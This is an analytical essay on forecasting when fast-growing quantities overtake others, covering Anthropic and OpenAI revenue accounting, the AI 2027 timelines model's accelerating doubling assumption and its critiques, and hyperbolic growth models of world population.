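OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, the platform keeps part of the payment. You and Bye (2026) explain in the Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the share it receives. This raises Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's, so it overtakes OpenAI's sooner than it would if both companies used the same method.

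The size of the effect depends on how one corrects for it. A Reuters analysis cited by Business Standard found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue from sales made through them, and that these sales made up half its revenue in 2025. Subtracting the partners' share lowers Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. This adds $\ln(1/0.92) = 0.083$ to the distance in the crossover formula, which delays the crossover by four weeks at the growth rates Epoch assumed. In March, though, Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI more than three times as fast, so the correction delays the actual crossing by only about a week.

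One can also correct the comparison by adding the partners' share to OpenAI's revenue. This seems to be why OpenAI's figure for September was first reported as nearly $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that its figure of $68 billion counted gross revenue from partnerships so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* describes a cruder calculation, in which investors took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later reported. That gives exactly $68 billion, so this account is plausible, and the figure may not be a careful measure of gross sales.

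If it is roughly right, however, gross accounting raises OpenAI's revenue by about 40%. Anthropic's lead at the end of September then shrinks from more than $20 billion to about $3 billion. Applying the same 40% to the spring figures moves the crossing to around the start of May, which is still well before August. (OpenAI may have sold less through partners in the spring, in which case the delay would be shorter.)

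A stricter comparison would exclude sales through cloud partners. Business Standard reports that OpenAI excludes them from its own figures, which conflicts with You and Bye's account. If half of Anthropic's sales still go through partners, its direct sales were running at about $40 billion a year in October, and it has not yet overtaken OpenAI. This measure understates Anthropic's revenue, since the company keeps about 84 cents of every dollar its partners take in, but it shows how much the result depends on the definition of revenue, because halving Anthropic's figure more than eliminates its lead.

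The companies also calculate run rates from very short periods. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, so a single strong month can raise the figure quickly. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, below the $71 billion run rate at the quarter's end, as expected for a growing company. Differences this small don't change which company is ahead, though they could easily move the date of the crossing by some days. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its run rate.

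### Why the forecast was late

Epoch predicted that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in revenue, and on the reported figures it did. Epoch got the date wrong mainly because Anthropic's growth rate changed. At the growth rates Epoch assumed, Anthropic would have had to start the year at about $15 billion, rather than $9 billion, to overtake OpenAI at the end of March. Anthropic announced the $9 billion figure itself, so an error that large would be unexpected.

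OpenAI's revenue grew about as forecast, from $20 billion to almost $50 billion in nine months. That is a rate of 3.4 times a year, the same as Epoch's estimate. Anthropic's revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in just over three months, a pace that would have multiplied it nearly a hundredfold in a year. Its growth then slowed to the equivalent of about 6 times a year between early April and the end of October. Over the whole ten months it averaged 14 times a year, above Epoch's interval of 8 to 12.

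You and Bye suggest that AI agents for programming became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that this may have caused a temporary jump in revenue. Because a company catching up with a larger rival can grow partly at the rival's expense, they also look at the two companies' combined run rate. It rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, growing faster than in 2025, so Anthropic cannot have gained only by taking OpenAI's customers.

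The crossing fell inside Epoch's 90% interval, near its early end, but this supports the method less than it seems to. Putting the extremes of the two growth-rate intervals into the formula gives dates only from mid-August to the end of 2026. The rest of the interval's width presumably came from scatter in the revenue reports, and that extra width happened to cover a change in growth that the method had left out.

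Every more cautious version of the forecast did worse. The fit with a break predicted the overtaking about eight months too late, and the companies' own projections put it later still. The reasons for caution were sensible, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth did eventually slow, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's revenue also rose by about half in the third quarter, to around $10 billion, according to IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Anthropic's quarterly revenue therefore stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's.

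### How much one case can prove

The direction was fairly easy to predict. Anthropic needed to make up only a factor of 2.2, and its yearly growth multiple was about three times OpenAI's. If Anthropic's growth had slowed from 10 times a year to 4 while OpenAI kept growing 3.4 times a year, Anthropic would still have overtaken it, though only after about five years. A forecast over a few months is also weak evidence of whether a company can make up a factor of 100 over a decade.

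A larger problem is that people notice a possible crossover when a small company has been growing unusually fast, and they rarely publish forecasts about small companies growing at an ordinary pace. Epoch's method also excludes some fast-growing companies, because it starts each series when a company's revenue reaches $1 billion a year. A rival that grew tenfold a year and then stalled at $300 million would never enter the comparison. You and Bye note that every other company devoted mainly to developing AI models was below $1 billion a year at last count. To learn how often fast-growing challengers overtake, one would have to list them all before knowing which would succeed, then count how many did.

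Choosing cases for their steep trends also tends to exaggerate those trends. A company's measured growth over a year or two reflects both lasting advantages and luck, and the fastest-growing companies have probably had more luck than most. Their growth should therefore slow on average, even if their businesses don't change. Anthropic's growth rose instead, which is surprising, but one case can't establish that the usual expectation is wrong.

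Extrapolation has also failed for the same two companies. In early April, extending Anthropic's growth since the start of the year would have given a run rate of about $400 billion by the end of October, five times the actual figure. OpenAI's growth matched Epoch's trend almost perfectly until September and then stopped, and by the end of November the trend was more than 20% too high.

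## The claim that the starting level drops out when growth accelerates

When a quantity grows steadily, a lower starting level delays it by one doubling time for each missing doubling. If growth accelerates, later doublings take less time than earlier ones and the delay can shrink. In one widely read forecast of AI progress, cutting the starting level by a factor of 60 billion did not change the date at which the fastest curve reached infinity. Critics saw this as a sign that the model was broken. Its creators replied that changing the starting level requires changing a second number as well.

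*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human ability within about a year. The forecast estimated when the first stage, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", might happen. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any programming task at a leading AI company as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

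### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's trend of about seven months since 2019 and the faster pace since 2024. They were unsure how the doubling time would change after that, so their simulation mixed three cases. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

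In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Write $T_0$ for the first doubling time and $d$ for the fraction that relates each doubling to the one before, here 0.9. (The AI Futures team later named $d$ the doubling difficulty growth factor.) The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$t_n = T_0 + T_0 d + T_0 d^2 + \dots + T_0 d^{n-1} = \frac{T_0(1 - d^n)}{1 - d}$$

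The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum by $d$ and subtracting the result from the original sum. Every term cancels except $T_0$ and $T_0 d^n$, which leaves $(1-d)\,t_n = T_0(1 - d^n)$.

As $n$ grows, $d^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds

$$\frac{T_0}{1-d} = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before the start of 2029. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold appears in this formula.

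A superhuman coder needs only a finite number of doublings, so the threshold still has some effect. Lifland thought the coder would need a horizon of ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Both count working time, at 2,000 hours a year. From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, these thresholds are 16.3 and 10.0 doublings away, which take 37 and 29 months in the accelerating case and 73 and 45 months with a constant doubling time. The 80-fold disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast by more than two years if growth is steady and by less than eight months if it accelerates.

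The curve is hyperbolic, since its growth rate rises as a power of the horizon, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, after that date, and got a complex number.

The full simulation also drew the first doubling time and the threshold at random from wide ranges, and added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap. It sped up progress as AI systems began to help with AI research, and applied this separate source of acceleration even to the runs that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027.

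### The test with 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested the simulation by changing only the starting horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the model that discussed this test and traced the result to the geometric series. titotal pointed out that even with a starting horizon of one nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the accelerating curve would reach the threshold before the end of 2029.

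Both results of the test follow from the series. Fifteen nanoseconds is 36 doublings below 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings take 13 years. In the accelerating case, they delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months. The accelerating runs therefore kept the peak early, while the other runs, more than half of the total, pushed the median back by about eight years. The peak came well before the 45-month limit because some runs had a shorter first doubling and AI help with research sped up all the runs. So even in this test, the starting level dropped out of only the accelerating part of the forecast.

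In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi agreed that the experiment had exposed a fault. The altered model gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025, which is implausible for an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon. He thought acceleration should begin only once AI can handle tasks of at least several minutes, because before that it needs such close supervision that it saves little time. He didn't think the fault undermined the published forecast, which started from 15 minutes.

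Lifland's first reply was similar. He accepted that the result was probably wrong and said he would have given strong acceleration a much lower chance if AI had started from a much shorter horizon. He had chosen the probability with the present horizon in mind, and the code did not adjust it when someone changed the horizon. In May 2025 he revised the model so that acceleration became more likely as the horizon grew, instead of having a chance fixed at the outset. This change alone moved the median of the time-horizon model back by five months.

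### Moving the whole curve

The AI Futures team gave a fuller answer in late 2025. They argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and therefore on its horizon rather than the date. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should go back to an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings took longer. This shifts the whole curve to the right, so it reaches any given horizon later but with the same doubling time at that horizon.

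Their example was a start of one millisecond. That is 900,000 times shorter than 15 minutes, or 19.8 doublings. Each step back along the curve lengthens the doubling time by a factor of $1/0.9$, so the first doubling now takes

$$\frac{4.5}{0.9^{19.8}} \approx 36 \text{ months}$$

Dividing by $1 - d$ gives about 362 months until the curve reaches infinity, compared with 45 before, so the date is about 26 years later.

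The two ways of lowering the start lead to very different delays. The following figures give the extra time needed to reach a ten-year horizon, compared with a start of 15 minutes:

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Accelerating, first doubling kept at 4.5 months | Accelerating, whole curve shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 4.5 months | 0.8 months | 5 months |
| 1.5 minutes | 15 months | 2.4 months | 19 months |
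| 1 millisecond | 7 years | 7 months | 26 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 13 years | 8 months | 159 years |

On the shifted curve, the starting level matters more than it does under steady growth, because the missing doublings are the slow ones. Accelerating growth makes the starting level irrelevant only if the forecaster fixes the current doubling time separately.

Whether to hold the doubling time fixed depends on why the starting level is lower. If AI in 2025 had really been a million times less capable, nobody would have observed a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it makes little sense to keep that figure. The 15-nanosecond test describes this situation, and here the team's reply is convincing. But if METR had overstated every model's horizon by a factor of ten, the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months. If each later doubling still took 10% less time, the curve would reach infinity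 on the same date, and the ten-year horizon would come only 2.4 months later. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in METR's horizons are mostly shared across models, so the second case is more relevant to measurement errors.

The reply is weaker there, though the team could still defend it. They base their belief in acceleration on how hard it is to get from one task length to another, so if the true horizon were shorter, they might expect the easier doublings to come later. That would justify changing $d$ or the point at which acceleration begins, but not replacing a doubling time that METR had measured.

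Realistic errors in the starting level would change the forecast by months. Zvi thinks a strict standard might put the 2025 horizon at a few minutes, but he rules out 15 seconds. Starting at three minutes would delay the ten-year horizon by about two months if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, and by about a year if the whole curve shifts later.

### How much depends on d

With the first doubling time fixed, the forecast depends mainly on $d$. Starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months gives these dates:

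| d | Time until the formula reaches infinity | Time until a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30 months | 28 months |
| 0.90 | 45 months | 37 months |
| 0.92 | 56 months | 42 months |
| 0.95 | 90 months | 51 months |
| 0.99 | 37.5 years | 68 months |
| 1 | never | 73 months |

Small changes in $d$ move the date of infinity a long way because the formula divides by $1-d$. Raising $d$ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the wait. The date of the ten-year horizon is less sensitive, but the same change still delays it by 14 months, far more than the 2.4 months added by a tenfold cut in the starting level when the doubling time stays fixed. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland noted that a $d$ of 0.99 counts as super-exponential but has little practical effect, since there are too few doublings for the savings to add up.

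In April 2025 the model set $d$ to exactly 0.9 in every accelerating run. titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had neither explained this choice nor allowed for uncertainty in it, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Zvi agreed that the model should have treated $d$ as uncertain, but added that the true value could make progress faster as well as slower. Lifland added the uncertainty in May. The AI 2027 website also carried a graph in which, according to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the curve would reach infinity after 30 months at that rate, compared with 45 months at $d = 0.9$.

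### Must horizons eventually become infinite?

The AI Futures team has two main arguments that $d$ is below 1. The first concerns an AI that is better than the best human at practically every task. It would succeed at almost everything people can do, however long it takes them, so there would be no task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, and its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

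When Lifland and Jurkovic first published the model, they were not sure of this. They thought even a superhuman AI might succeed less often as tasks got longer, which would keep its horizon finite. titotal noticed that they were unwilling to endorse the only argument for a curve that reaches infinity. titotal also doubted the conclusion itself. A thousand-year task is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, and a person could accomplish a great deal in that time. An AI that succeeded at 80% of such tasks would already be a superintelligence, and titotal saw no reason for its horizon to jump to infinity.

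The team has since become more confident. They replied that some of the disagreement came from people defining task length in two different ways. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, there will always be tasks too hard for any AI. But METR measures how long people take, so an AI needs only to match people on tasks that people can finish, and it gets a comparable amount of time.

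To illustrate this, the team imagined human programmers working 100 times faster. A sped-up programmer could make 100 attempts in the time a normal one has for a single attempt. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success and the programmer can recognise a correct result, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. The sped-up programmer would therefore meet the 80% standard on a task that a normal programmer fails 98% of the time. However, recognising a correct result is difficult in much long-term work.

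Another problem, which Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed Lifland for AXRP, is that METR bases task lengths on the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, in an hour, and an AI can do such tasks 30% of the time, the AI far outperforms people in general, but METR's method would put its 50% horizon below an hour. An AI could therefore be better than people and still have a finite measured horizon. Lifland accepted the point and said he preferred to define a task's length as the time a suitable specialist takes when they keep working until it is finished.

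Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must eventually be faster than exponential. The horizon could double at a constant rate for years and then accelerate shortly before reaching infinity. The team concedes that such an abrupt change is conceivable but finds it unlikely. Lifland expects a warning sign first, with the curve that relates AI's success rate to task length flattening as AI gets better at long tasks. He told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

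A commenter on the December 2025 version of the model argued that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might rise to 1,000 and then 10,000 years but would never be infinite. The AI Futures Project replied that exponential growth is more common, but that METR's trend should be super-exponential on the way to human-level AI. The team also argues that an enormous finite horizon would still require acceleration if it arrived soon. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, a 15-minute horizon reaches a million working years in a little over 12 years, so a superintelligence with a horizon that long would require accelerating growth only if it arrived before about 2037.

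### Do long tasks have more in common?

The other argument for a $d$ below 1 concerns the skills that tasks require. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate pieces of specialised knowledge. Lifland told AXRP that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks mostly means getting a little better at skills the AI already has, such as planning, dividing up a problem and noticing mistakes. Almost every long project uses these skills at many steps, so a small improvement in them should lengthen the horizon a lot. Lifland admits that he has struggled to state this intuition rigorously.

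titotal doubted that it was true of people and doubted even more that it was true of language models. A beginner can often get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a year-long job tends to need someone with years of experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

Zvi mostly sided with Lifland. He argued that someone who has learned the basic components of a job and can sustain an effort reliably for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. Ten years is harder for people largely because they age and their priorities change, which does not apply to AI. He accepted that errors can build up over a long task but thought a system that could recover from them would overcome this.

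titotal later raised a harder question for the argument. With the original parameters, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and the series confirms this, because by then a doubling takes only 12 days. Companies cannot add much computing power, data or staff in five weeks. titotal asked what would make an AI so much more reliable in that time. One possible answer is that AI would by then be doing the research, but the model already counts that effect separately, and titotal suspected that it was counting the same acceleration twice.

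Some simple mathematics makes it clearer what a defender has to show. Suppose that an AI makes unrecoverable mistakes at a constant rate of $\epsilon$ per hour of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\epsilon t}$, and this equals 80% when

$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.8}{\epsilon} \approx \frac{0.22}{\epsilon}$$

Doubling the horizon means halving the rate of unrecoverable mistakes. If the rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. For the horizon to become infinite, the rate must fall to zero or stop being the same for all tasks, so that some tasks fail early and the rest can continue indefinitely. Zvi mentions both possibilities. In the five weeks that titotal describes, the rate would have to fall tenfold.

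*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that something like this is already happening in software work whose results are easy to check. An AI that can keep testing its work can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. Redwood Research believes that horizons at 50% reliability are well past that point for such tasks. It adds that in many other kinds of work, AIs show poor judgement and find it hard to recognise their own errors.

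If Redwood Research is right, $d$ could be well below 1 for tasks with automatic tests and close to 1 for vaguer ones. A superhuman coder has to do both kinds of task. Lifland and Jurkovic accounted for this in a second model by adding months for AI to learn to work from a vague description without ready-made tests. Lifland's median estimate for that step was six months, and a group of professional forecasters put it at about 18 months.

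The team had also cited two pieces of evidence from recent trends for the original model. One was that METR's doubling time had shortened since 2024, which titotal thought might equally be a temporary burst or a switch to a faster exponential. The team agreed that this was weak evidence and said it relied more on the two conceptual arguments. The other was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that the shorter delay makes progress look faster than it is when measured by release date. Zvi agreed, and Lifland said he would remove the argument.

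### How Lifland chose a value

Neither conceptual argument gives a number for $d$. For the later model, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be relative to one another, without first working out what value of $d$ his estimates implied, and then looked for the value that fit them best. His median was about 0.92. He also gave some weight to past data, and a much lower value, such as 0.7, fits that data badly.

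He told AXRP that he had mixed feelings about using past data in this way, because his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on the past trend. titotal also showed that quite different curves could fit METR's results about equally well. The choice of $d$ is therefore mainly a matter of judgement, and Lifland himself says it is "very hard to set the shape of the superexponential".

His estimates didn't quite match the formula, which made doublings get easier too soon. From his own experience as a programmer, he expects strong acceleration to begin when tasks take between a few weeks and a few months. He thinks a four-month project needs much more planning and correcting than a one-month project, but that the difference between a one-hour task and a four-hour task is smaller. The team kept the constant $d$ because it could not find an equally simple formula that fitted better.

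Suppose, under this compromise, that each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, and only then do doublings get shorter. Growing from 15 minutes to 40 hours takes 7.3 doublings, or 33 months. A starting level ten times lower would add 3.3 doublings of 4.5 months each and delay every later date by 15 months. So on the view that seems closest to Lifland's own intuition, an error in the 2025 starting level would have shifted later dates by as much as it would under steady growth.

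### The model since April 2025

The largest corrections to the original model concerned how much AI would speed up research. Lifland estimated that AI sped up AI research progress by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between these points, the simulation should have used a factor of 1.87, but a bug made it use 3.06. Fixing the bug made the median about nine months later. Another correction, for diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier discoveries, had already added 13 months in May 2025.

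Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, prompted corrections that together moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

At the end of December 2025 the team replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of programming about three to five years later than the previous model had, in significant part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model also measures the difficulty of each doubling by the effective compute it requires (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) instead of by the months it takes. If the first doubling takes a tenfold increase in effective compute and $d$ is 0.92, the second takes an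 increase of $10^{0.92}$, or 8.3-fold, and the infinite series of doublings takes a finite total of 12.5 orders of magnitude. The calendar date then depends on how quickly effective compute grows.

Over the same period, Lifland became more confident in acceleration. By the time of his AXRP interview, published in August 2026, he had raised his probability of super-exponential growth from 45% to 90%, though he allowed for a wide range of values of $d$. He had chosen 45% partly to give similar weight to his own view and the views of people who disagreed with him. The change makes the median depend more on $d$, because the median now almost certainly falls among the accelerating runs, which could not determine it on their own at 45%.

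The team's dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The team defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later in the year, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier still. By then, its model no longer relied on METR's time horizon alone to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

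The December 2025 model's forecast depends heavily on acceleration. When one user set $d$ to 1, the automated coder arrived only in 2042. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing $d$ alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It does not endorse so much sensitivity to one number, and presents a rival model with eight parameters instead of 33. The 21-year shift from changing $d$ is far longer than the delay from a tenfold error in the 2025 starting horizon, which was at most 19 months under the assumptions compared above.

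## When growth speeds up with the level already reached

The AI Futures team defended its accelerating curve by linking the speed of each doubling to the time horizon that AI had already reached. Applied generally, this idea contradicts the claim that the starting level drops out of the forecast. If a quantity grows faster because it is larger, one that starts low also grows slowly and takes a long time to reach the size at which it grows quickly, so the starting level determines the forecast date.

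### A power law for growth

The standard equation of this kind is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ determines how strongly growth responds to the current level $A$. The proportional growth rate is $kA^{r-1}$. When $r = 1$, this rate is $k$ and growth is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, the rate rises with $A$.

To solve the equation, move everything that contains $A$ to one side, which gives $A^{-r}\,dA = k\,dt$, and integrate from the starting level $A_0$:

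$$\frac{A_0^{1-r} - A^{1-r}}{r-1} = kt$$

With $r$ above 1, the term $A^{1-r}$ shrinks to zero as $A$ grows. The left-hand side therefore has a finite limit, and $A$ reaches infinity at

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

This is hyperbolic growth, and the time until its singularity now depends on the starting level. When $r = 2$, the wait is $1/(kA_0)$, so halving the starting level doubles it. More generally, a starting level $c$ times lower makes the wait $c^{\,r-1}$ times longer, while a $k$ that is $c$ times lower makes it $c$ times longer. An error in the starting level therefore changes the wait less than an error by the same factor in $k$ if $r$ is between 1 and 2, and more if $r$ is above 2.

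The accelerating curve in AI 2027 follows this law. Doubling from a level $A$ takes a time proportional to $A^{1-r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic set that fraction to 0.9, which gives

$$r = 1 + \log_2(1/0.9) \approx 1.15$$

With $k$ unchanged, starting 1,000 times lower makes the wait $1000^{0.152}$, or about 2.9, times longer, so the 45 months to infinity become about 129. With $r = 2$ they would become 45,000 months, so the delay from a low start depends heavily on the exponent.

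The phrase "with $k$ unchanged" carries most of the disagreement over AI 2027. The growth rate at the start is $g_0 = kA_0^{r-1}$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g_0}$$

$A_0$ no longer appears, just as it drops out of the AI 2027 forecast when the first doubling time stays fixed. But someone who has inferred $k$ from history or theory, instead of measuring today's growth rate, needs $A_0$ to calculate that rate.

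### What a lower start costs

Whenever growth depends only on the current level, starting lower delays the whole curve by the time needed to climb from the lower start to the higher one.

In the table below, a quantity that starts at 100 takes ten years to reach one million under every law. The last two columns show how long it takes from lower starting levels, with $k$ unchanged.

| Growth | Equation | Time to reach $A^*$ | Start at 100 | Start at 50 | Start at 10 |
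|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $dA/dt = k$ | $(A^* - A_0)/k$ | 10 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Exponential | $dA/dt = kA$ | $\ln(A^*/A_0)/k$ | 10 years | 10.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Double-exponential | $dA/dt = kA\ln A$ | $\ln(\ln A^*/\ln A_0)/k$ | 10 years | 11.5 years | 16.3 years |
| Hyperbolic, $r = 1.15$ | $dA/dt = kA^{1.15}$ | $(A_0^{-0.15} - A^{*\,-0.15})/(0.15k)$ | 10 years | 11.5 years | 15.5 years |
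| Hyperbolic, $r = 2$ | $dA/dt = kA^2$ | $(1/A_0 - 1/A^*)/k$ | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |

Under linear growth the start is irrelevant here, because the quantity gains about 100,000 a year and covers the first hundred in hours. With $r = 2$, half of the original ten years goes on getting from 100 to 200, and a quantity that starts at 10 has to do its slowest growing first. (The double-exponential figures depend on the units, because growth under that equation stops at $A = 1$.)

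All of this assumes that the growth rate depends on the level already reached. Growth can also accelerate for outside reasons, such as investors putting in more money each year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. If the growth rate depends only on the date, starting ten times lower delays reaching a thousand times the original starting level by less than two months. The delay in reaching a million times that level is even shorter, because the missing growth is made up later, when growth is faster. The starting level would keep its full effect if the acceleration depended on the level instead.

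### World population and 13 November 2026

The best-known fit of the power law is to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gathered 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster.

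Their best fit had $r$ almost exactly 2 and reached infinity in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, presumably as a joke.

With $r = 2$, the wait is inversely proportional to the population, so the same percentage error in the population count shifts the predicted date by fewer years as the date approaches. A 10% undercount would have delayed the predicted date by about 135 years for a forecaster in the year 800 and by about seven years for one in 1960. The three researchers similarly calculated that, with the data available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

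The date has now passed, and population growth has been slowing for more than half a century. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half. The 1960 formula predicted growth of about 14% a year by 2020.

For decades, though, the forecast looked good. Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?*, a short online check of the fit against later data, dates the departure to around 2000. Population figures from Kremer's 1993 paper, discussed below, show how this happened:

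| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 curve (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade | Growth on the 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.28 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 3.97 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.03 | | 3.1% |

In the mid-1970s, the population's growth rate fell below the forecast curve's. But rapid growth in the 1960s had put the population about 12% above the curve, which took some 20 years to catch up. Anyone who checked the forecast against population totals would have found it accurate long after its central assumption, that growth speeds up as population rises, had failed.

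### Why size might speed up growth

The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism for the law in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that inventing something costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.

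He adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income falls back to a fixed level. Suppose output is $Zp^{\alpha}$, where $Z$ is the level of technology, $p$ is population and $\alpha$ is below 1 because land is limited. Income per person is then $Zp^{\alpha-1}$. If this stays constant, population must grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. With $q$ for research productivity per person,

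$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{q}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the power law with $r = 2$.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of additional yearly growth, and growth was close to zero when population was close to zero, as the model predicts. When he let the data determine the exponent, his estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.9 to 2.4. Applied to the 1960 population, his coefficient gives a wait of 63 years, until 2023, which roughly matches the 1960 forecast.

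Ancient population figures are partly guesswork, but Kremer points out that random errors in them would bias the data against his result. An undercount in one period makes growth over the next look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly.

A natural experiment provides more direct evidence about starting levels. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and the same population density, so the larger ones began with more people. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but Tasmanians lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island's population had died out thousands of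 years earlier. The regions' technology therefore ranked in the same order as their land area, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance.

The equation fits the sizes of the gaps much less well. Kremer chose the growth constant that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500. For the Americas, which had less than half the Old World's land, the same constant predicts a density of only 0.056, about a sixth of the actual figure. With this constant, the formula reaches infinity around 1570 in the Old World and after AD 15,000 in the Americas. The evidence supports the idea that a low start delayed growth, but by less than the equation implies. It covers only five regions, which also differed in the quality of their land, so it cannot establish much more than the direction of the effect.

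Uncertainty about the starting level also makes the growth constant uncertain. Kremer's main data put world population in 10,000 BC at 4 million, though he notes that some estimates are as high as 10 million. If the whole world is treated as one region, the lower figure requires a growth constant 2.5 times as large as the higher figure does to reach the known population of 1500. A forecaster in 1500 who extended the curve would have put the singularity at about 1610 using the lower ancient figure and about 1780 using the higher one, even though both forecasts start from the same population in 1500.

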